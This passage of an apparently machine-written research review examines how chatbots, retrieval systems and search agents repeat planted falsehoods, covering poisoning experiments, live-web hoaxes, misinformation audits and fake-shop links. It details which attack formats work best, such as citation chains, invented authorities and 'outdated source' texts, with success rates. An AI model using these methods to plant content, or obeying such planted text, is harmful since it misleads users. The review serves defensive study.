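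The results also have little to do with a model's age, which the group averages obscure. GPT-4o, from 2024, is in the frontier group, while the newer GPT-5-mini is in the cheaper group. Among the three OpenAI models in the frontier group, GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o to all five attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted invented authorities and denials better than GPT-4o did, but it was more vulnerable to the other three attacks, with an ASR 33 points higher for supposed updates. The comparison supports the view that more capable models resist some forms of false claim, but not that each new generation is harder to fool.

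GPT-5.2 also followed the direct instruction in 94% of cases. The instruction was in a passage that the system supplied as material for the answer. Hidden commands almost never worked on the models that Chen and colleagues tested, but those commands were in invisible parts of a web page.

Results for the same attack can differ greatly between laboratories. Zhang and colleagues reported that the more fluent version of CorruptRAG succeeded against GPT-4o on 85 to 89% of questions, depending on the question set. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested that version with the same model, retriever and number of passages, and it succeeded on 36 to 57%. They kept only questions that the system could already answer, which excludes some questions that are easier to attack, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Comparisons between attacks within one study are therefore more reliable than any single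 percentage.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also found uneven results, using a different attack that needs the retriever to select two documents together. The attack succeeded in 46.7% of trials with GPT-5.3, 53.3% with GPT-4o, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% with Llama 4. These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests there were few trials, so only Llama 4 clearly differs from the others.

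Attackers are combining the methods that work. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a single document that explains how the facts supposedly changed and then cites several seemingly independent authorities for the new version. A model can't tell from the document alone that one author invented all the authorities.

### Simple, agentic and multi-agent designs

A system's design can matter as much as the model inside it. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested four systems that all used GPT-5-mini and planted one document per question in the Natural Questions collection. The test used 921 questions whose top ten passages included good evidence for the correct answer.

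The simple system read ten passages and answered once. The agentic system could search any number of times and reopen individual documents. In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argued over several rounds, and then another copy wrote the final answer. The recursive system received every passage from every article that seemed relevant, typically about 2,600 passages, and wrote code to sort and compare them.

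Korn tested two kinds of planted document, an ordinary false passage in the style of an encyclopedia and a CorruptRAG text. Both supported the same wrong answer. The ASR figures below cover only cases in which the planted document reached the system and the system had answered the question correctly without it.

| Design | Correct answers, no planted document (%) | ASR, ordinary false passage (%) | ASR, CorruptRAG (%) |
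| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 92.0 | 49.3 | 81.9 |
| Agentic | 92.4 | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| Debate | 56.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Recursive | 91.5 | 16.1 | 24.4 |

Letting the model search for itself cut CorruptRAG's success almost in half and the ordinary passage's success by more than two thirds. An agent that searches again can find that most sources disagree with the planted one. This took only a few seconds longer, with a median of 11.0 seconds per question compared with 6.4 for the simple system. But when the agent was wrong, it often adopted the attacker's reasoning as well as the answer. Under CorruptRAG, 63% of its wrong answers repeated the planted text's language about outdated or incorrect sources, compared with 34% of the simple system's. An earlier agent did worse under a heavier attack of five planted texts per question, for which Zou and colleagues recorded an attack success rate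 of 72% on Natural Questions.

The recursive system was the most resistant, but it took 79.5 seconds per question. Korn can't say why it did so well. It may have compared sources more carefully, or the planted document may have had less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. Adding passages on a smaller scale doesn't seem to help much. When Zhurekbay and colleagues increased the number of passages from five to 20, DenialRAG's success rate rose from 89% to 93% on Mistral-7B and fell only from 88% to 83% on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

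The debate system's results are hard to use. The system gave no definite answer on 41% of questions even when nobody had planted anything. Korn rebuilt it from a published design with a different model, and he warns that his version may be worse than the original.

A planted text must reach the model and then persuade it, and Korn's experiment also measures these two steps separately. In the simple system, the ordinary false passage reached the model for about 61.5% of questions and succeeded in 52.1% of those cases, consistent with its overall attack success rate (ASR) of 32.8%. CorruptRAG reached the model almost every time and had an overall ASR of 83.0%, the same rate that Zhurekbay and colleagues found for this attack and model. To explain the 50.2-point gap, Korn compared the two documents on questions for which both had reached the model, so that only their content differed. He attributes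 32.2 points to more persuasive content and the other 18.0 to better retrieval. In the agentic system, which runs its own searches, content accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points, so improving the retriever alone would remove only a small part of CorruptRAG's advantage there.

Fang and colleagues found that more elaborate systems also remained open to poisoning, whether they searched in several steps, held conversations, handled images or acted as agents. Most added defences had far less effect than changing the design. Korn reports that in their benchmark, rewording the question lowered CorruptRAG's ASR on Natural Questions from 88% to 83%, and perplexity filtering had no effect. InstructRAG, which tells the model to be sceptical of what it reads, lowered it by 26 points. Moving from the simple system to the agentic one lowered it by 38 points, though the two studies differ in more than the defence.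 *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) also argues that ASR does not capture everything a defence does.

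## Do public AI assistants repeat falsehoods planted on the live web?

In laboratory poisoning tests, researchers choose the collection, the retriever and often the exact question. Someone who plants a claim on the live web controls none of these. A search engine has to index the page and rank it well, the assistant has to run a search, and the company behind the assistant can change the system at any time. The evidence from the live web comes partly from individuals who planted one claim and asked chatbots about it, and partly from audits that put a fixed set of questions to several assistants.

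### Planting a single claim

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". It ranked him first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account that within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking, though Claude did not. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it was not satire. He reported that the chatbots then seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

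Despite Schneier's title, the assistants must have found the page by searching rather than through training data, because a day is too short to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic, so Germain had an easy data void to fill.

The assistants could reasonably have mentioned the page, since no other source was available. But Germain points out in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that a person who found the ranking on his website might suspect bias, because he had put himself first. An answer beginning "according to his own website" would have alerted users to that possible bias.

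The trick also worked for a list of invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. It failed for Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider. She published a rival hot-dog ranking with herself on top, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain suspects his version ranked better because several blogs and his own BBC article had repeated it by then, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, exposing a hoax can raise its ranking. But the same coverage can also supply the correction. When a commenter on Schneier's blog asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, it described the page as deliberately fake.

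Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. The problem includes commercial manipulation as well as jokes. Germain mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, though about half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers repeated a question.

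In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner describes how he made a false claim appear to have two sources. 6 Nimmt! is a real card game, but as far as Stoner knows it has no world championship. He registered 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release announcing that he had won the title in Munich in January 2025. Then he added a paragraph about his victory to the game's Wikipedia article, citing the press release. The work took about 20 minutes, and several leading models later named him as world champion. The Wikipedia paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until April 2026, when it disappeared within minutes of Stoner publishing his account.

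A model that searched for the champion would find Wikipedia and a specialist website in agreement, but the Wikipedia paragraph's only source was the press release, so the agreement wasn't independent corroboration. A model could have discovered this by following one citation. Stoner asked only a few models, so his test shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

The most troubling of these hoaxes involved medicine. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues they left that it was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements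 thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper includes a statement that it is entirely made up. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing the condition as "relatively rare", Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched.

Some of these answers responded to questions that named bixonimania, about which there was little else to find. Others responded to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, so people who had never heard of the condition could learn about it from a chatbot. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how training data shapes a model, but the short interval again makes it more likely that the chatbots found the claim through search, at least for the first answers. By 2026 models could also have picked up the claim in training. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told the journal Nature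 that year that the condition was probably made up, then said a few days later that it was real.

Some scientists also cited the preprints in their own work. The newsletter aicentral reports that the journal Cureus retracted one such paper after Nature asked about it. The newsletter also corrects a viral claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. That number was OpenAI's estimate of all health-related questions ChatGPT receives per day.

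### Did false answers double in a year?

People are more likely to publicise hoaxes that work, so a success rate has to come from audits. The most widely quoted audit is NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which tested the ten leading chatbots on false claims about politics, health, international affairs and companies, all taken from NewsGuard's own database. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the researchers used three kinds of prompts: neutral ones that asked about the claim, leading ones that assumed it was true, and malicious ones that tried to get around the model's safeguards.

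The chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The lower two rows of this table are derived from those figures.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
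| Repeated the false claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

Correct answers also became more common. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose by about a third rather than doubling. The press release from NewsGuard (2025) announced that the average "fail rate" had doubled, but NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) counts a non-response as a failure, and by that definition the rate fell from 49% to 35%. Users still received about twice as many false answers, and a refusal is less harmful than a falsehood to someone who would have believed it.

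Results from just two months are also weak evidence of a trend. NewsGuard (2025) recorded a fail rate of 40% in June 2025, when the claims concerned breaking news such as the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. The rate fell to 25% in July and rose to 35% in August. Eleven chatbots took part in both June and July, so most of the 15-point fall between those months probably reflects the claims NewsGuard chose.

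NewsGuard blames web search, which exposes chatbots to what it calls a polluted information ecosystem. That is plausible for chatbots that had previously refused to discuss recent news, but it doesn't explain the change in Perplexity, which has always answered from web searches. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated 47% of them a year later, according to figures in The Decoder. Claude and Gemini had the lowest rates, at 10% and 17%. All the published scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 prompts per chatbot. If so, Perplexity repeated false claims in 14 answers and Claude in three, and small differences between chatbots mean little.

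One claim in the August audit, invented by a Russian influence operation, was that the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared his compatriots to a flock of sheep. Six of the ten chatbots, including Claude, repeated it as fact. The Decoder traces the story to the Pravda network, which Alyukov and colleagues also studied. Copilot had stopped quoting the network's websites in March 2025 but then cited its posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

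NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has a commercial interest in these results. Its page about the audit invites readers to ask about working with it. NewsGuard also chooses the claims and judges the answers. This doesn't show that the numbers are wrong, but it is a reason to compare them with audits by others.

### Why news audits disagree

Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard supplied false narratives and fact-checks, and journalists at the American broadcaster NPR reviewed the chatbots' answers. The journalists concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

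| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | NPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of test | August 2025 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Questions | Apparently 30 | 13, each asked eight times | 30 |
| Subject | False claims in the news | Kremlin-linked claims | Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims |
| Main result | 35% repeated a false claim | 5% supported a false claim | About 75% debunked the claim |

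NPR's result is closer to NewsGuard's than the headlines suggest. NPR's debunk rate of about 75% is ten points above NewsGuard's August 2025 figure and the same as its July 2025 figure. The comparison is loose because NPR used no malicious prompts and had its own rules for classifying answers, but it gives little support to the idea that chatbots got much worse at debunking falsehoods in 2025 or recovered in 2026.

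The 5% figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Alyukov and colleagues left out Perplexity and Inflection's chatbot, the two that did worst in NewsGuard's audit, but this explains little of the gap. They did include ChatGPT and Copilot, which repeated 40% and 37% of the false claims in NewsGuard's audit. The two audits nearly agree on Gemini, which supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers in the Alyukov audit and repeated them in 17% in NewsGuard's. Yet Gemini was the worst of the four chatbots in the Alyukov audit, where it gave two thirds of all the supporting answers, and the second best of ten in NewsGuard's.

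Wording is probably part of the reason. A malicious prompt simulates a user who wants propaganda. A chatbot that complies has failed to prevent misuse, but it may not have believed anything it read. Such prompts belong in a test of misuse, but including them in the average overstates how often ordinary questions get false answers. Leading questions are a fairer test because people who have already seen a falsehood may well ask about it that way. NPR wrote one neutral and one leading question for each of 15 narratives. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots challenged the premise.

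The language of the question matters too. For NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses either contained a false claim or gave no answer. Alyukov and colleagues and NPR asked questions only in English, so their lower error rates don't extend to other languages.

Auditors also differ in what they count as repeating a claim. Alyukov and colleagues checked whether an answer confirmed the claim. NPR checked whether an answer began by correcting the falsehood, whether it analysed the premise or sources accurately at some point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer as a debunk if it passed all three tests, a complete failure if it failed all three, and "muddled" otherwise. Muddled answers counted against the chatbots in the 75% figure.

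One of NPR's examples shows why such answers are hard to classify. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation. An auditor checking for any sign of doubt would find it there, even though a user who read only the opening would be misinformed.

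NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only complete failures. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even against this lenient standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared. A summary and a chatbot from the same company can therefore differ in reliability, so an audit of one is weak evidence of how the other performs.

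Google objected that the queries were rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first objection applies to nearly all these audits, because researchers select claims that somebody is trying to spread. The audits are therefore useful for finding weaknesses but give a poor estimate of how often a typical user gets a false answer. Some wrong answers also don't come from false pages. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources.

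### Before and after a fact-check

A chatbot can debunk a rumour far more easily once someone has published a fact-check. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested this since February 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim shortly before publishing a fact-check, then asked again after publication.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. Each entry can cover several models, and Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked in total, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate. In five of the six later entries, a model persisted with its original mistake. In the sixth, Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but made a new error by denying that he was mayor.

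Several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that the fact-checks, rather than just chance or other news coverage, caused at least some of the improvement. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that when it retested the same claims on its consumer website, the site consistently debunked them. But Google retested after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks were already available for the models to find, so its result doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier.

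Most of the errors are weak evidence about planted text, because in 27 of the 33 entries from before publication the models misidentified a picture or video. Sometimes they were too sceptical, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. One error, however, fits the pattern of a planted claim. A Gemini model correctly said there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor, but then asserted that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. As evidence, it linked to fake news articles of the sort Full Fact often debunks.

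Timing could explain part of the difference between audits, because a chatbot could do better on old rumours than on new ones without any change in its judgment. Full Fact asked its questions before it had published its own correction. NPR's narratives had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many had been circulating for months. NewsGuard attributed the high fail rate of June 2025 to breaking news, when false claims spread before accurate reporting is available.

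### Risky shops

A planted falsehood can be an entire website impersonating a well-known brand. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to cloned websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. According to TechSpot, such sites take orders, deliver nothing and steal payment details.

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiting, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products and whether they had regional websites. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall.

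These figures include any mention of a risky site, even in a warning. Of the answers that mentioned one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it (also reported by Landymore, 2026, in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site, which is a better measure of credulity than the 9% that mentioned one. ChatGPT was the most careful, warning against the site in 24% of its answers that mentioned one.

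Even the 5% includes some errors that no scammer caused. Podqi counted abandoned web addresses as risky because a scammer could take them over later, and the assistants sometimes made up regional shops for brands that have none. The assistants gave risky addresses in 16% of answers to questions about regional sites and international shipping. In one case, Perplexity described an unrelated website as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

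Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. A well-known brand has an official site and many reputable sellers that can appear in the results instead of fakes, while a small brand may have only one genuine page. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two September rounds. Podqi, which ran the study, sells protection against risky links. It used prepared questions rather than real purchases, so the study can't show how many people lost money.

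### Flooding the web or filling a gap

The hoaxes exploited subjects that nobody else had written about. Some governments appear to be working on a larger scale, publishing large amounts of material so that language models absorb it through training or search. Critics call this LLM grooming. Researchers disagree about whether it works, or whether chatbots repeat propaganda mainly on topics with little reliable coverage, known as data voids.

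There is good evidence that the flooding itself happens. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, cites investigations which found that the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at training data than at human readers. The model's developers removed the network from their training data. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank. It published 100 reports and more than half a million words in nine days, reportedly to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. An advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

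The volume and intent of a campaign don't show that it changed any answers. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite Pravda sites in response to many kinds of question. But of the 34 answers that referred to the network, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Prompts about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked produced no such answers. The network also copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so it doesn't appear to be targeting subjects they have missed.

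This is good evidence that gaps matter, but it doesn't rule out grooming. A flood of articles would probably have the most effect where there are few other sources, so successful flooding could produce the same pattern. Links in an answer also show only what the assistant found by searching, not whether Pravda articles influenced the model during training, which is the route many accounts of grooming emphasise.

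Counting links to known propaganda sites can also miss propaganda narratives that appear elsewhere. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known outlets missed most of the marked results, because similar content also appeared on mainstream sites. Russian propaganda may therefore have influenced more than the 8% of answers that cited Pravda. The 5% of answers that supported a false claim is a better guide, since it doesn't depend on where the claim came from.

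It is at least feasible for planted text to influence a model through its training data. Web text passes through extraction and quality filters before training, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) models how much planted text would survive. In its experiments, fairly natural-looking text could still affect the trained model. NPR cites a study in Nature in which models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries that have little media freedom. The researchers suggest that state control of the media shapes what models say. But a government that controls most of what people publish in a language has far more influence over the training data than a network of 150 websites competing with the English-language press.

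An attack can also combine deliberate manipulation with a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found that one attacker-controlled page could be enough to mislead a model with web access. Germain and Stoner had done much the same by hand. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his own tests AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. A propagandist can add questionable sources, but reliable ones may be scarce for ordinary reasons, such as the subject being too minor for any newspaper to cover.

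## Can a search agent find the truth when false pages are among its results?

When an assistant on the live web repeats a planted claim, an auditor usually can't tell whether it found nothing better or found good evidence and relied on the false page anyway. In a controlled experiment, researchers supply the search results, so they know which pages are false and whether the assistant could have found the truth.

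### One false article in an invented world

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small imitation webs containing 15,476 articles on 77 sites. GPT-5 wrote the articles, which cover laws, companies and court cases that don't exist. For each topic it produced factual accounts, slanted accounts and detailed falsehoods. The researchers designed 43% of the sites to have low credibility, so an agent had to deal with some bad sources even before they planted anything.

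The subjects are invented so that models can't rely on stored knowledge. On a question about the real world, a model might ignore a false page only because it learned the right answer in training, which wouldn't show how well it weighs evidence. Some invented answers are still guessable, so Shah and Ozgur asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and dropped any that it got right at least twice. That left 587 questions. Six OpenAI models answered each one ten times with normal search results and ten times with a false article added.

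The agents had one tool for searching and another for opening an article in full. Each search returned ten results, each with a title, a snippet and the site's name. Agents could use the tools for up to 100 rounds. The researchers told them that some articles might contain fabrications and advised them to compare sources. In the adversarial condition, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search's results and left everything else in place.

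One question is about the maximum penalty, under an invented law, for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. Four articles on different sites give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million and claims that the "much-cited" lower figure comes from an early draft of the law. An agent had reason to doubt the higher figure because only one article gave it, that article relied on a study no other source mentioned, and its site read like a conspiracy blog. Another search or two would have been enough to notice most of this.

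| Model | Correct with normal results (%) | Correct with one false article on top (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| o4-mini | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| o1-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 lost almost three quarters of its correct answers when a false article was among its search results. It used its tools an average of 6.61 times per question with the false article and 6.45 times with normal results, so the contradiction prompted almost no extra checking. The models' stated confidence stayed high even though their accuracy fell sharply.

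Some agents didn't check the false page against other sources, while others found the truth and rejected it. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave that answer. More effort didn't guarantee success on ordinary difficulties either, as when GPT-5 used its tools 162 times to build a timeline of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

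To check that the questions were fair, Shah and Ozgur gave 50 of them, all from one world, to people who used the same search tool. The people got 98% right with normal results and 93% right with the false article on top, without knowing which condition they were in. The sample is small, and the paper doesn't explain the 93%, a score that 50 answers marked right or wrong can't produce. People also answered each question in both conditions, so someone who saw the normal results first might have remembered the answer. These problems are unlikely to explain the gap of about 75 points between people and GPT-5. The test supports the only claim Shah and Ozgur base on it, that the evidence was sufficient to answer the questions.

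The experiment is less informative about why the models failed. The false article in the worked example ranked first, but it also described the correct answer as superseded, much like the CorruptRAG texts that worked so well against GPT-5.5 and other models in the poisoning experiments. The models also had trouble with these worlds when the search results were normal, and even GPT-5 got a third of the questions wrong. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how the best current agents would do.

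### Invented products among real search results

Most people who use search agents ask about things that exist, and often about what to buy. In March 2026 the makers of a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake reviews and rankings of it online. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several chatbots then listed it among their top choices.

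Chen and colleagues tested this sort of manipulation on 13 models with a benchmark called SearchGEO. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will use them. The benchmark has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers saved ten real Google results and replaced up to three of them with pages promoting an invented product or service. An agent's first search always returned the false pages. Follow-up searches on a related subject could also return them, but searches on more distant subjects returned only real results.

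No model recommended an invented product when the researchers had planted nothing, so the planted pages caused every failure in this table.

| What the attacker plants | Average ASR, 13 models (%) | ASR, Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A command in the hidden text of one page | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| False evidence in the hidden text of one page | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| A false claim in a result's snippet but not on its page | 1.2 | 2.3 |
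| One page from an invented authority, such as a research institute | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Three pages of different types that agree without citing one another | 24.8 | 72.7 |
| An invented authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2 | 65.9 |
| All of the above | 13.4 | 31.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall ASR, 0.0%, followed by GPT-5.4-mini with 0.8%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, 31.4%.

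The last two attacks in the table bear on how well agents weigh evidence. In the citation chain, the agent could see that the review and the forum post relied on the first page, so they added little evidence. Yet the chain worked at least as often as the separate sources on 11 of the 13 models. The chain also included an invented authority, so this isn't a clean test of whether models notice dependence between sources, but they plainly didn't discount the dependent pages much.

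The subject also made a large difference. Across all the models, the citation chain succeeded in 66% of cases in consumer technology, 42% in law, 23% in health and 18% in finance. Models may have firmer stored knowledge about diabetes treatments or plausible investment returns than about which encrypted storage service is best this year. They may also have learned to be more cautious about health and money.

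The most resistant models avoided the false claims in different ways, and the number of searches a model made was a poor indicator of its resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 2.3 times per question on average, often remarked that the planted pages might be a coordinated campaign, and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on what it already knew. This protects a model only on subjects it already knows about, and GPT-5.4-mini did badly when asked about new software add-ons. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, 4.9 times per question, but its attack success rate (ASR) was 9.1%.

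### Answers that move without endorsing

An attack can also influence an answer without getting the product recommended. Chen and colleagues had a model score each answer from 0, if it matched a reference answer, to 1, if it fully matched the attacker's claim. They then subtracted the score of the same agent's answer with no planted pages. They counted a "silent shift" if the difference was at least 0.3 and the agent hadn't endorsed the product. For example, an answer might present the invented product as one reasonable option among several.

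Among answers that didn't endorse the product, 15.0% had shifted in this way after the citation chain, compared with 2.5% after hidden commands. Hidden commands had almost no effect on recommendations, so 2.5% is probably close to the rate at which answers drift for unrelated reasons, and the rest of the 15% looks like a real effect. Counting both endorsements and shifted answers, the citation chain noticeably changed about 47% of answers, compared with its ASR of 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an ASR of zero, had silent shifts in 8 of 264 cases (3.0%), which is hard to distinguish from ordinary drift.

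A model asked to review its own answers would probably miss many of the errors caused by false pages. On the consumer technology questions, each model rated the credibility of its own answers, and GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers without being told about the attack. For answers that endorsed the invented product, the models' own ratings averaged 0.61 out of 1, while GPT-5.4-mini's averaged 0.30. For the other answers, the two ratings were nearly the same.

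Chen and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt on three of the more vulnerable models. It ranked types of source by reliability, told the agent to treat all web content as potentially hostile, and required two or three independent sources before the agent accepted a claim. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. On Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt stopped hidden evidence completely but didn't reduce the success rate of the citation chain, which was 65.9% without the prompt and 68.2% with it. An attacker can meet the requirement for two or three sources by supplying three, unless the agent can tell that they aren't independent.

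The software around the model can raise or lower the ASR. In the standard set-up of the agent software OpenClaw, the invented authority's ASR fell on DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 but rose from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers didn't identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the false pages, judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, where it came second. Chen and colleagues ran two checks for bias in its favour. Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers and agreed with every verdict. When Claude rewrote a sample of the false pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results changed. These checks make it unlikely that its low ASR is an artefact, though nobody has rejudged the full set with a different model. Some of the endorsements were mild, because the judge also counted hedged recommendations, such as advice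 to consider the product after talking to a doctor. About 30% of the saved real results had only a snippet, so the false pages may have faced weaker competition than they would on the web.

### Is the top result the problem?

Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents anchor on the first result, treating its position as a sign of reliability, but Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of position. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, they moved a group of three false pages around the list. The three agreeing pages misled the model in 77.3% of cases at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. For the citation chain, the figures were 69.0%, 64.3% and 65.1%.

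| | Shah and Ozgur | Chen and colleagues, position test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Six OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Task | Find a specific fact | Recommend a product or service |
| Useful stored knowledge | Almost none | Some, about the subject but not the invented product |
| False pages | One | Three |
| What a search returns | Titles, snippets and site names | Titles, snippets and, for most results, the page text |
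| Position of the false pages | Always first | Top, middle or bottom |

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Shah and Ozgur always put their false article first, so their experiment shows that an article in that position can do great damage, but it can't show whether the same article would have done less in fifth place. They call anchoring a hypothesis and say that testing it would require varying the rank. Chen and colleagues did vary the rank, but with about 44 questions per position, their test could easily have missed a difference of ten points or so.

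Other evidence mostly favours Chen and colleagues. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false documents in 100 research tasks and tested two open-source research agents, each with three models. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents were at the front of the results, 65.5% when they were spread out and 64.5% when they were at the back. *SafeSearch* added one unreliable page to five real results and found only slightly more failures when it came first. *DRNOISE* added a false document to the collection without fixing its rank, and Gemini 3.5 Flash still fell from 96.3% correct to 26.0%.

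Rank could still matter when an agent has to choose which pages to open. In SearchGEO and SafeSearch, a search returned the text of the pages, so the agent received the tenth result along with the first. In Shah and Ozgur's worlds, the agent saw only titles and snippets, so an agent that opened the first article and stopped would never read the second. The effect of rank could be tested by varying the position of a false page for agents that have to open each article, but none of these studies did so.

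### One false page or several

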